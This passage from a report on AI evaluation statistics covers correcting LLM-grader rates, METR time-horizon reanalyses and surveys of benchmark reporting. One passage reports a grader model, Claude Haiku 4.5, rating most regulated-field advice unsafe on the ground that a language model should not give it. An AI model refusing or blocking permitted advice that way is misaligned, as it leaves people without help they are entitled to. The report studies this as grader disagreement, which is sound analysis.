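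When violations are very rare, the grader with the higher J can be the worse choice. At a violation rate of 1%, a grader with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity (J = 0.85) needs about seven times as many runs as one with 60% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity (J = 0.60). The second grader misses more violations but produces almost no false flags.

### Recovering the true rate

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is with an imperfect test. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978, solves the equation for the true rate:

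estimated rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example this is (0.0377 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.0077/0.77, or 1%.

The evaluator has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which both people and the grader have marked. Small mistakes matter a great deal here. If the evaluator thought that the specificity was 96.5%, the estimate would be 0.35%, and at 97.5% it would be 1.6%. The confidence interval therefore has to cover uncertainty from the calibration set as well as the test set. Lee and colleagues use this variance:

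variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − v)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + v² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / J²

Here f is the flagged rate in the n test runs, v is the estimated violation rate, and s and c are the sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₁ violations and m₀ clean runs. For small samples, Lee and colleagues also add two imaginary marks, one correct and one incorrect, to each part of the calibration set, and about two of each kind to the test set. In their simulations, with 1,000 test items and 200 calibration items, these intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the raw marks almost never contained it, except at a few success rates.

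Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects for the grader's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose people label 1,000 further runs, chosen at random, and find ten violations. The grader flags eight of the ten, plus 30 clean runs, or 38 in total, so it overstates the rate by 2.8 percentage points. Subtracting that from the 3.8% it flagged in the test set again gives 1%.

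A refined version, PPI++, starts from the rate that people found and adjusts it by a weight λ:

estimate = human rate + λ × (flagged rate in the test set − flagged rate in the calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI. A poor grader gets a λ near 0, so the estimate depends mostly on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, and that PPI++ with the best λ does at least as well as any alternative for pass-or-fail marks. Applying these variance formulas to the example, with 10,000 test runs and 1,000 calibration runs, gives:

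| Method | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Grader's raw marks | 3.8% | 0.19 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.0% | 0.76 points |
| PPI | 1.0% | 0.59 points |
| The 1,000 human labels alone | 1.0% | 0.31 points |
| PPI++ | 1.0% | 0.29 points |

Two of the three corrections are less precise than using the human labels alone, and PPI++ adds only as much information as about 170 more human labels. Arawjo advises against using a grader whose squared correlation with human marks is below 0.2. The squared correlation here is 0.16, although 97% of the grader's marks are correct. Graders are more useful when their marks are accurate and failures are common. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven language models beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini did beat them on AlpacaEval, which is easier to mark.

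When violations are rare, using the grader to choose which runs people check is more efficient. With the same 1,000 labels, people could check all 377 flagged runs and a random 623 of the cleared ones. Weighting the cleared runs by their share of the total would give a standard error of about 0.20 points. The sample of cleared runs would contain only one or two violations on average, so the evaluator would still need an interval suited to small counts.

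The corrections also make different assumptions about the calibration set. Evaluators often add violations to it because a random sample contains so few. Lee and colleagues show that Rogan–Gladen still works then, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but PPI does not. If half the calibration runs were violations, the grader would understate the rate in that set by 8.5 points, and ordinary PPI would wrongly add those points to the 3.8%, giving 12.3%.

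A company may only need to know whether violations are below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts the limit into a flagged rate, then lowers that rate to allow for uncertainty in both data sets. A limit of 2% becomes 0.03 + 0.77 × 0.02, or 4.5%. If the evaluator knew the grader's error rates exactly, the agent would need a flagged rate below 4.2%, and its 3.8% would pass. With error rates estimated from the 1,000 calibration runs, the flagged rate must be below 3.5%, so the agent fails. Feng and colleagues call the loss from estimating the error rates the "oracle gap".

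### When one calibration set serves two models

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator may calibrate a grader on one model's outputs and reuse the result for others. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that this can reverse a comparison. If the grader has a different sensitivity or specificity on the new model, the bias in the Rogan–Gladen estimate is:

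bias = [θ × (difference in sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (difference in specificity)] / J

The positive case is now a correct answer, θ is the new model's true accuracy, and J comes from the model used for calibration. Dividing by J magnifies the mismatch, especially when the grader is weak.

Fiedler compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. The graders saw each model's reasoning with the final answer letter removed and judged whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the true accuracy. Fiedler used a random third of the questions for calibration and the rest for testing.

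On the biology questions, Gemma was correct 76.6% of the time and Qwen 71.8%. The table shows the estimates with Mistral Large as the grader.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw marks | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, calibrated on each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
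| PPI++, calibrated on each model, same number of labels as Qwen only | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model, twice as many labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. With these differences, the formula gives a bias of about −46 points in Gemma's accuracy, which explains most of the actual error. Calibrating on each model separately avoided a narrow interval around a wrong estimate, but Gemma's J was so close to zero that the interval became too wide to be useful.

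PPI++ got the direction of the difference right but overstated the lead, and both of its intervals in the table miss the true difference. It overstated the lead by a similar amount with the other grader, Gemma 4 31B. All the estimates used the same split of the questions, so one unrepresentative calibration sample may explain all the overestimates.

Fiedler recommends checking J for each model, and the difference in J between models, before trusting a shared calibration. This check can reveal a bad calibration, but passing it does not show that the calibration is good. In biology, the 95% intervals for the difference in J excluded zero for both graders, a clear sign of trouble. In mathematics they included zero, but the shared calibration still failed. The true difference was 0.3 points in Gemma's favour, while the estimates were −8.9 and −5.7 points, with intervals that excluded zero.

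Raw marks sometimes gave the right answer by luck. On law questions, for example, Mistral Large overstated both models' accuracy by similar amounts, so its estimate of the difference between them was almost exactly right. Judging reasoning without the final answer is an unusual task, so the J values may be lower than in ordinary grading, but the bias formula does not depend on the task.

### Changing the grader, the wording or the order

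Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested how much verdicts depend on the grader and on wording. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, and the six graders answered six yes-or-no questions about each. The graders agreed 92% of the time on whether English responses about violence and similar topics were safe, with an alpha of 0.60. For advice and decisions in regulated fields, they agreed 74% of the time, with an alpha of −0.04. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of this advice unsafe, and its stated reason was that a language model should not give it, so part of the disagreement was about what counts as safe.

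The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each piece of advice in ten ways meant to keep its content. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts 78% of the time. Some of the changed verdicts may have been right, because the rewrites included a more enthusiastic and a more cautious version, and overconfident financial advice can be less safe. The graders also ran at their default temperature, so some of the variation may be random. Translation caused clearer errors. In one case, Gemini marked a Hindi response unsafe because it lacked warnings, but marked the English original safe even though it lacked them too.

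Messing varied the grader's prompts and found that its instructions also affect the results. Arawjo lists other documented biases, including preferences for longer or more confident answers, for answers in a particular position and for the grader's own outputs. In a constructed example, a new prompt shortened an assistant's feedback and raised its true quality by 1.5 points out of 25. The grader favored longer feedback, so its scores showed a change of −0.08 points. Correcting those scores with 15 human labels per version gave an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

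Order effects are easier to remove. Suppose a grader chooses the first answer in 20% of comparisons regardless of quality and judges the rest correctly. If people prefer a new agent's answers half the time and the evaluator always shows them first, the grader will choose them 60% of the time. Marking every pair in both orders and averaging the results would correct this to 50%. Other values would still be pulled toward 50%, so a true preference of 70% would come out as 66%.

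If a grader favored its own outputs, its sensitivity would be higher or its specificity lower on them than on other models' outputs. Calibrating on another model's outputs would miss this, so the evaluator also needs human labels for outputs from the grader's own model. Graders do not always overrate models from their own family. In Fiedler's biology test, grades from Gemma 4 31B put the older Gemma model's accuracy at 67%, ten points too low, and overstated Qwen's accuracy.

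Marking the same outputs several times reduces only a grader's random errors. If the grader in the rare-violation example had, independently on each marking, a 3% chance of flagging a clean run and an 80% chance of flagging a violation, the majority of three markings would flag 1.2% of runs, close to the true 1%. If it flagged the same runs every time, the figure would stay at 3.8%. Fiedler had Mistral Large mark each test answer five times because its verdicts varied. Gemma 4 31B marked each answer only once because its marks had been highly consistent in early trials, but it still reversed the biology comparison.

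### Why agreement does not show that graders are right

Graders can agree because they make the same mistakes. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave the same verdict on the safety of every piece of regulated advice in all six languages, which would also happen if it never detected a problem. Graders from different developers may still share errors, because developers may train their models on similar data.

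Arawjo demonstrates the risk with 860 real student essays on four topics. Trained human raters had found no significant difference in quality between the topics (p = 0.47). On a random sample, a panel of six language models from six providers agreed with the human raters at a weighted kappa of 0.66, conventionally called "substantial". But the panel's average scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), mainly because it overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. After PPI correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31).

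In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, the risk of such a false finding was greatest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because even a small bias becomes statistically significant when a grader has little random error. For pass-or-fail marks, a higher kappa reduced the risk, but one simulated grader with a kappa of 0.81 still produced false findings about 37% of the time.

Human labels have the same limitation. Rogan–Gladen and PPI correct a grader's estimated rate towards the judgments of the people who labelled the calibration set. If those people all miss a certain kind of violation, the corrected rate will leave it out too.

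### What a report should disclose

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for reporting results from automated graders. Together with the evidence on human raters, they suggest that a report should state:

- the grader's exact model version, instructions and settings, and how many times it marked each output;
- which outcome counts as positive, the rate before and after correction, and the correction method;
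- how many calibration outputs fell into each combination of human and grader marks, separately for every system compared;
- how the evaluator chose those outputs, and whether anyone had used them to adjust the grader;
- who the human raters were, how often they agreed (both raw and corrected for chance), and how the evaluator settled disagreements;
- whether the confidence interval covers the test set, the calibration set and repeated marking.

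The counts are the most useful item, because readers can use them to calculate sensitivity, specificity, J and kappa, and to see when a calibration set is too small. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition, but if 1% of runs are violations, 30 random runs will contain none 74% of the time, and the evaluator will then learn nothing about the grader's sensitivity. When J is low or differs between systems, Fiedler advises evaluators to make a weaker claim instead of choosing the correction that gives the most favourable result.

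## Reanalysis: time horizons at 50% and 80% success

A time horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds at a given rate. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR, a non-profit research organisation, introduced the measure in March 2025 and applies it mostly to software work.

To find the human times, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task as fast as they can. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, or an expert's estimate if there are no usable ones. The agent then makes several runs at each of 228 tasks, which range from about a second to just under 30 hours, and a program marks each run as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic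 curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the predicted success rate on a task with human time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. For p to be 80%, (t/h)^β has to be 1/4, so:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon therefore depends heavily on the slope. The table shows an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. The last column uses the same formula with 1/99 in place of 1/4.

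| Slope β | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12 hours | 1.2 hours | 20 seconds |
| 0.8 | 12 hours | 2.1 hours | 2.3 minutes |

METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% one. In a note on the limits of the metric, METR warns that the 80% horizon is not an independent estimate, because a single two-parameter curve is fitted to the whole range. If an agent gets better at tasks it usually fails, the fitted curve can become shallower and the agent's 80% horizon can fall.

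### What the intervals cover

METR calculates its confidence intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap, which resamples the 79 families of related tasks, then the tasks within each family, then the runs of each task. METR refits the curve to each new sample.

For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, METR published a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The upper limit was so high because only 14 of the 170 tasks then in use took people eight hours or more. If a resample leaves out most of the long tasks that the agent failed, few failures are left to limit the fitted curve, and the estimated horizon can be much longer. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, raised the number of long tasks to 31. The new estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes, with an interval from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

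The improvement did not last, because the next model also passed most of the long tasks. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper limit is more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite, so it is based entirely on extrapolation.

The bootstrap also treats the families as a random sample from some population of software tasks, although METR built and selected them without a rigid rule. The intervals account for chance variation in which tasks are sampled, but not for a change in the population. When METR changed the tasks and the testing software in January, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

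### METR's reanalysis of the 50% horizon

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its model's regularization and tested how much other modelling choices mattered. Regularization penalises extreme parameter values to stabilise estimates. METR's penalty applied to steep slopes, which made every curve too shallow. A strong agent passes most of the suite, and a shallower curve that still fits those passes crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

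The logistic curve has a similar problem. It predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. In the fit, a failure where the curve predicted 99.9% success counts ten times as much as one where it predicted 50%, so a few such failures can flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that every run on tasks under 15 minutes counted as a success. Although the altered record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

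METR tried eleven other ways to fit the data, including a curve that never predicts more than 99.5% success and several methods that assume no particular formula. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives lowered 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models made the best predictions for task families left out of the fit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) also found that a shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. METR's figures imply that the shared slope gives Opus 4.6 horizons of about 8.4 hours at 50% and 1.6 hours at 80%, compared with 12 and 1.2 hours from the standard curve.

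METR also recalculated the horizons without the 34 tasks whose instructions and solutions are public, since a developer could have trained on them. Most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five machine-learning tasks caused nearly all of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised these five. METR suspects that the model is unusually good at this kind of optimisation work.

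METR is least sure about errors in the human times. It estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. The longest tasks are measured least well, and only 5 of the 31 in the January suite have times based on human attempts. Some tasks are also among the longest because someone overestimated their length, so 50% horizons near the upper end of the suite's task lengths are probably too high.

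To estimate the size of this bias, METR added extra random error to the human times, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7.6 hours. The shared-slope estimate barely changed, at 7.9 hours, so the two methods nearly agreed after the correction. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

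| Source of error | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Effect on recent 80% horizons | Included in the intervals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of the curve | Down by up to 35% | Up by as much as 100% | No |
| Private tasks only | Mostly small, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 | Mostly down | Only as chance variation in the tasks |
| Noise in human times | Down by about 30% (0% to 60%) | Up by about 20% (0% to 50%) | No |

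METR points out that reasonable choices generally leave the estimates inside the published intervals. This is only partly reassuring, because the intervals are very wide and most of the corrections lower the 50% horizon. An interval that included these corrections would probably be centred lower.

Other conventions would raise the estimated horizon. METR ignores failed human attempts because people often fail for irrelevant reasons, but someone who gives up after six hours has at least shown that the task can take longer than that. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that counting failures would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. Hiring faster engineers to time the tasks would lower them. The estimated length of a recent horizon is therefore weakly supported. The data show that Opus 4.6 could do tasks on the scale of a working day rather than an hour,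 but not whether its horizon was seven hours or 12.

### Are 80% horizons overstated?

Some outside critics argue that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because tasks that take humans the same time differ greatly in difficulty for an AI system. Suppose a third of two-hour tasks are of average difficulty for an agent, and it has an 80% chance of success on each (odds of four to one). Its odds are 20 times better on another third and 20 times worse on the rest. Its chances on the three groups are then 80%, 98.8% and 16.7%, which average 65%. For the agent to average 80% on tasks drawn at random, the tasks would have to be shorter. One such reanalysis put the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, at less than a minute for random tasks, compared with METR's estimate of 15 minutes.

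METR staff replied that their method never calculates the chance of success on a task of average difficulty. The fit includes every run at every two-hour task, so the hard tasks already lower the success rate and flatten the curve. The critic accepted that METR's figure does not represent success on a task of average difficulty. A statistician who works with METR added that the reanalysis had mixed measured human times with rough estimates, so errors in the estimates would have looked like differences in difficulty. The statistician's own model gave recent 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's.

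Nguyen and Fithian provide a better test of the objection, because one of their statistical models estimates each task's difficulty and then averages over the differences. For the strongest of the 26 AI models they studied, the success curve from this method nearly matched the ordinary shared-slope curve. Such a close match would be very unlikely if ignoring differences in difficulty had inflated the 80% horizon tenfold.

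Most of METR's own corrections raise the 80% horizon, although using only private tasks usually lowers it, so there is no good evidence of a large overstatement on METR's tasks. But the estimate can double depending on the choice of curve, even before accounting for sampling error, so a buyer should not treat 1.2 hours as a safe limit. Naam (2026) separately objects in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times those in Google's. Such a gap could arise even if METR had measured its own tasks perfectly, because the companies' work is different.

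The 80% is also easy to misread as the chance of success on each task. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of an agent's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, while a standard model that treats runs as independent would predict about 60%. METR gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Agents on METR's suite are therefore often closer to the refund agent that always fails on the same tasks than to the one that fails at random, so retrying after a failure will help less than an 80% success rate suggests.

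### The trend

METR mainly wants to know how fast horizons grow, which is easier to measure than their level. If every human time were recorded as double its true value, every horizon would double but the growth rate would stay the same. Sampling error also partly cancels, because most models attempted the same tasks.

Errors that grow with task length do not cancel out of the doubling time, but they affect it less over a long period. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of roughly two seconds, and Claude Opus 4.5's is five hours, an increase of about 13 doublings. If METR had overestimated the length of the long tasks by a factor of two, the true increase would be 12 doublings, and the doubling time would be only about 8% longer. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, the horizon rose from 60 to 320 minutes, or 2.4 doublings. The same error would reduce that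 to 1.4 doublings and lengthen the doubling time from 3.7 months to 6.4.

The published trends fit this pattern. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days when the suite changed in January 2026, although METR had to reuse its old estimates for the earliest models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161). ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in the human times in several ways and found that doubling times never changed by more than 10%, but that a systematic error could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The analysis could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it had, the hard tasks would look too short and the growth too slow.

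Ability can improve unevenly even when the doubling time is steady. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally difficult for AI models, so an improvement from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. They also estimated each model's ability directly from its results. When converted to METR's scale, these estimates matched METR's horizons almost exactly. The chart is therefore good evidence of rapid improvement on these software tasks, even where the number of hours is doubtful. The long-run trend is well supported, and the acceleration since 2023 is probably real, though its size is less certain.

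### What a time horizon does not mean

METR warns against reading a two-hour horizon as the time an agent can work alone. The two hours refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. Joining short tasks together does not create a long one, so METR would count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times.

The horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR found similar horizons for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter ones for operating a computer by sight. The method may not apply to some tests. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, which should roughly track the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model could do it. METR's tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so the human times are closer to those of a new employee or a freelancer than to those of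 someone who knows the project.

A company therefore cannot hand an agent every task shorter than its 50% horizon. METR notes that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. It also notes that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, which is close to the 299 runs without a failure needed to support a 99% success rate. The measurement would also require that far fewer than 1% of the tasks be faulty. If 2% of them were impossible to pass, no model could exceed 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

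### Harder tasks in November 2026

By May 2026, the 228 tasks were almost too easy to measure the models' abilities, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported new results that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. The exponential growth therefore does not seem to be limited to the old tasks.

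Horizons from the new tasks are still not directly comparable with older ones, because revising the task suite alone can change a model's horizon by a factor of two, as the January revision did for one version of GPT-4.

METR also added tasks that a program cannot grade. Newsroom America describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these are hard to include in a logistic curve of passes and fails against human time. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that most tasks that take people more than 16 hours are not fully self-contained, and that METR may eventually have good reason to stop maintaining the original metric. Many of the possible replacements would not measure ability in human hours.

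## Surveys: what benchmark papers define, justify and report

METR publishes a 95% interval with each time horizon, but most benchmark results come with no estimate of uncertainty. In a survey published in November 2025, Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of 445 papers introducing language-model benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. The survey also recorded how the papers defined the property their benchmarks were meant to measure and justified their tests.

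The researchers started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, published up to 2024. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept 445.

For each paper, the reviewers examined the links from phenomenon to task, metric and claim. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is the share of answers that exactly match the key. The claim is what the benchmark's makers conclude about reasoning from that score. The table gives the main results as shares of all 445 papers, unless otherwise noted.

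| Link in the chain | Finding | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenon | Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Phenomenon | Used a contested definition | 47.8% of the definitions given |
| Task | Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Task | Chose tasks only by random sampling | 7.0% |
| Task | Chose tasks only because they were easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| Metric | Used exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
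| Metric | Used a language model as grader, at least in part | 17.1% |
| Metric | Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Claim | Offered evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Claim | Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

The 47.8% is a share of the papers that gave a definition, although Bean and colleagues later give it as a share of all benchmarks. Of all 445 papers, about 37% used a contested definition, 22% gave none, and about 41% used a widely accepted one.

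Because so few papers sampled tasks only at random, even those that report error bars can seldom justify applying them to new tasks.

The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes papers that only argued for their design, for example by suggesting that it captured users' intentions better than earlier tests did.

### Errors in the survey itself

For most papers, only one reviewer read the full text. Two reviewers read a random sample of 46, and their average agreement across 30 questions was 0.524 on the Brennan–Prediger kappa, which assumes that raters choosing at random would pick each option equally often. On a yes-or-no question, a kappa of 0.524 means that the two reviewers gave the same answer for 76% of papers. If they made errors independently and at the same rate, each was right about 86% of the time.

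If reviewers were 86% accurate on both "yes" and "no" papers, the correction for imperfect graders would change a recorded 53.4% to about 55%, but a recorded 16.0% to only 3%. The real error in the 16.0% is probably smaller, because reviewers can more easily tell whether a paper has error bars than whether its definition is contested. They may also miss a statistical test more often than they record one that isn't there, in which case the true share would be above 16%.

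The reviewers also relied on what the papers reported, so they could not tell whether the answer keys were right. Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as a worked example and call it generally valid for school mathematics, but Vendrow and colleagues had to remove or correct 27 of the 300 questions they checked from it.

The survey leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and it cannot show whether practice has improved since 2024. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a 2025 European review by Eriksson and colleagues, covers a wider range of disciplines. It reviews about 100 studies that discuss shortcomings of benchmarks, including contamination, poor documentation and incentives to game the results. Because it draws on studies that criticize benchmarks, it shows the variety of problems but not how common they are.

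### More recent reports

Later evidence is patchier but suggests that point estimates without intervals are still the norm. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) examined 28 reports of results from evaluations of hiring software, and 21 (75%) gave no measure of variability. The other 25% is higher than Bean and colleagues' 16.0%, but the sample is too small to show an improvement, since the 95% Wilson interval runs from 13% to 43%.

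*FlyAOC* (2026) reports that the influential agent benchmarks SWE-bench, WebArena, GAIA, AgentBench and OSWorld also published point estimates without confidence intervals or significance tests, and attributes this to the cost of running agents. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) answers "No" to a conference checklist question about whether it reports error bars. It explains that the researchers could not afford more runs and says that pass^k already captures the variation between runs.

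Neither reason is convincing. An evaluator can use the results already collected to calculate an interval that accounts for the choice of tasks. Pass^k measures how consistent the agent is, but evaluators still need an interval to show how far the estimate of pass^k could be from its true value.

Missing intervals matter more because the reported improvements are often small. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) collected the margins reported in nine papers on methods that improve agents automatically. The median was 3.4 percentage points and the lower quartile was 1.2. Detecting a 3.4-point difference with 80% power would require five independent runs of each method on SpreadsheetBench and 23 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Detecting a 1.2-point difference would require 33 and 181 runs, respectively.

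No comparable count seems to exist for system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three of them against STREAM, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. All three gave results on a version of the same virology test, but only Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro included labelled confidence intervals, and only the reports on OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 included a human baseline. Three reports on one subject cannot show how common intervals are in system cards, but they show that readers may not get the same information about different models.

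*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting, such as the temperature or maximum output length. Some of these settings may be published in sources the collection does not cover.

Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a result from only one party, so outsiders rarely have a second figure to compare. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their results differed by more than the 5% threshold set by Reuel and colleagues in 94 of 181 cases. The threshold does not account for sampling error, so chance may explain some of the smaller gaps. But chance cannot explain the gap on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, where three organisations reported GPT-5 scores ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

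Different test conditions are a more likely cause. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, faults at the companies that host models are the biggest source of evaluation errors, especially for new models, and the choice of scaffold strongly affects agents' scores.

### Estimating construct validity

Some researchers use statistics to look for the abilities behind benchmark scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, combines two earlier approaches. Psychologists' latent factor models explain many test scores by a few hidden abilities:

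score on a test = sum over abilities (weight of the ability in that test × model's ability) + error specific to the test

The error term allows for quirks such as an awkward answer format. Scaling laws instead predict scores from a model's size. Kearns connects the two by letting size affect the abilities, which in turn affect the scores:

ability = coefficient × log(number of parameters) + remainder

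Kearns also adjusts the scores, because accuracy does not rise linearly with ability. If c is the score from guessing, the adjusted score is log((score − c)/(1 − score)), apart from a shift and a scale factor. On a test with two options per question, this formula turns a raw score of 75% into 0 and one of 90% into 1.4.

The data were the results of 4,395 open models on 19 groups of questions from BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor model without the size term or the adjustment, one dominant ability explained 72% of the variance that the tests shared. With both added, the three largest abilities explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns interprets the dominant ability as a stand-in for model size.

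Adjusting the scores for the curve seems to better explain why the dominant factor disappeared. A version with adjusted scores but no size term divided the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%.

Adding size improved the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). This mainly confirms that size helps predict scores. Measures of absolute fit became slightly worse, which suggests that size does not affect scores only through the five abilities in the model.

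Kearns then held out one group of questions at a time, fitted each method to the weakest 80% of scores on it, and predicted the strongest 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new model and 1.47 for the best earlier method. The difference was not significant (p = 0.64), and 70% of it came from one group of questions about the order of events. Kearns's test treated the two sets of errors as separate samples. A more precise test, comparing the errors group by group, lowers the p-value to about 0.18.

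The sample of 4,395 models also provides less information than 4,395 independent models would. The leaderboard's models had only 64 distinct architectures, so many were closely related, but the criteria for comparing fits assume independent observations. Every question was also multiple choice, so skill at that format would look like a general ability.

The method therefore provides some convergent and discriminant evidence, by showing which tests' scores rise and fall together. It cannot show that a group of tests measures "reasoning", because Kearns named the abilities after seeing which tests went together. The data included no measure of consistency, calibration or rule-breaking, so this approach has not tested the validity of those metrics.

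Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, by contrast, treats high correlations between benchmarks as a reason to summarise the benchmarks in a single capability index. Some of those correlations could be based on as few as five models. With five models, the rank correlation between two unrelated benchmarks would have a standard error of 0.5.

### When rankings hold but scores do not

An invalid or imprecise score may still put models in the right order. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that rankings are the main scientific product of benchmarks. His best evidence comes from image recognition. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Compass and Certificate* recounts that when researchers built new test sets for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of the 2010s, accuracy fell by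 11 to 14 points but the order of the models hardly changed. The order held even when researchers retrained and tested the models on ImageNot, a data set of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible.

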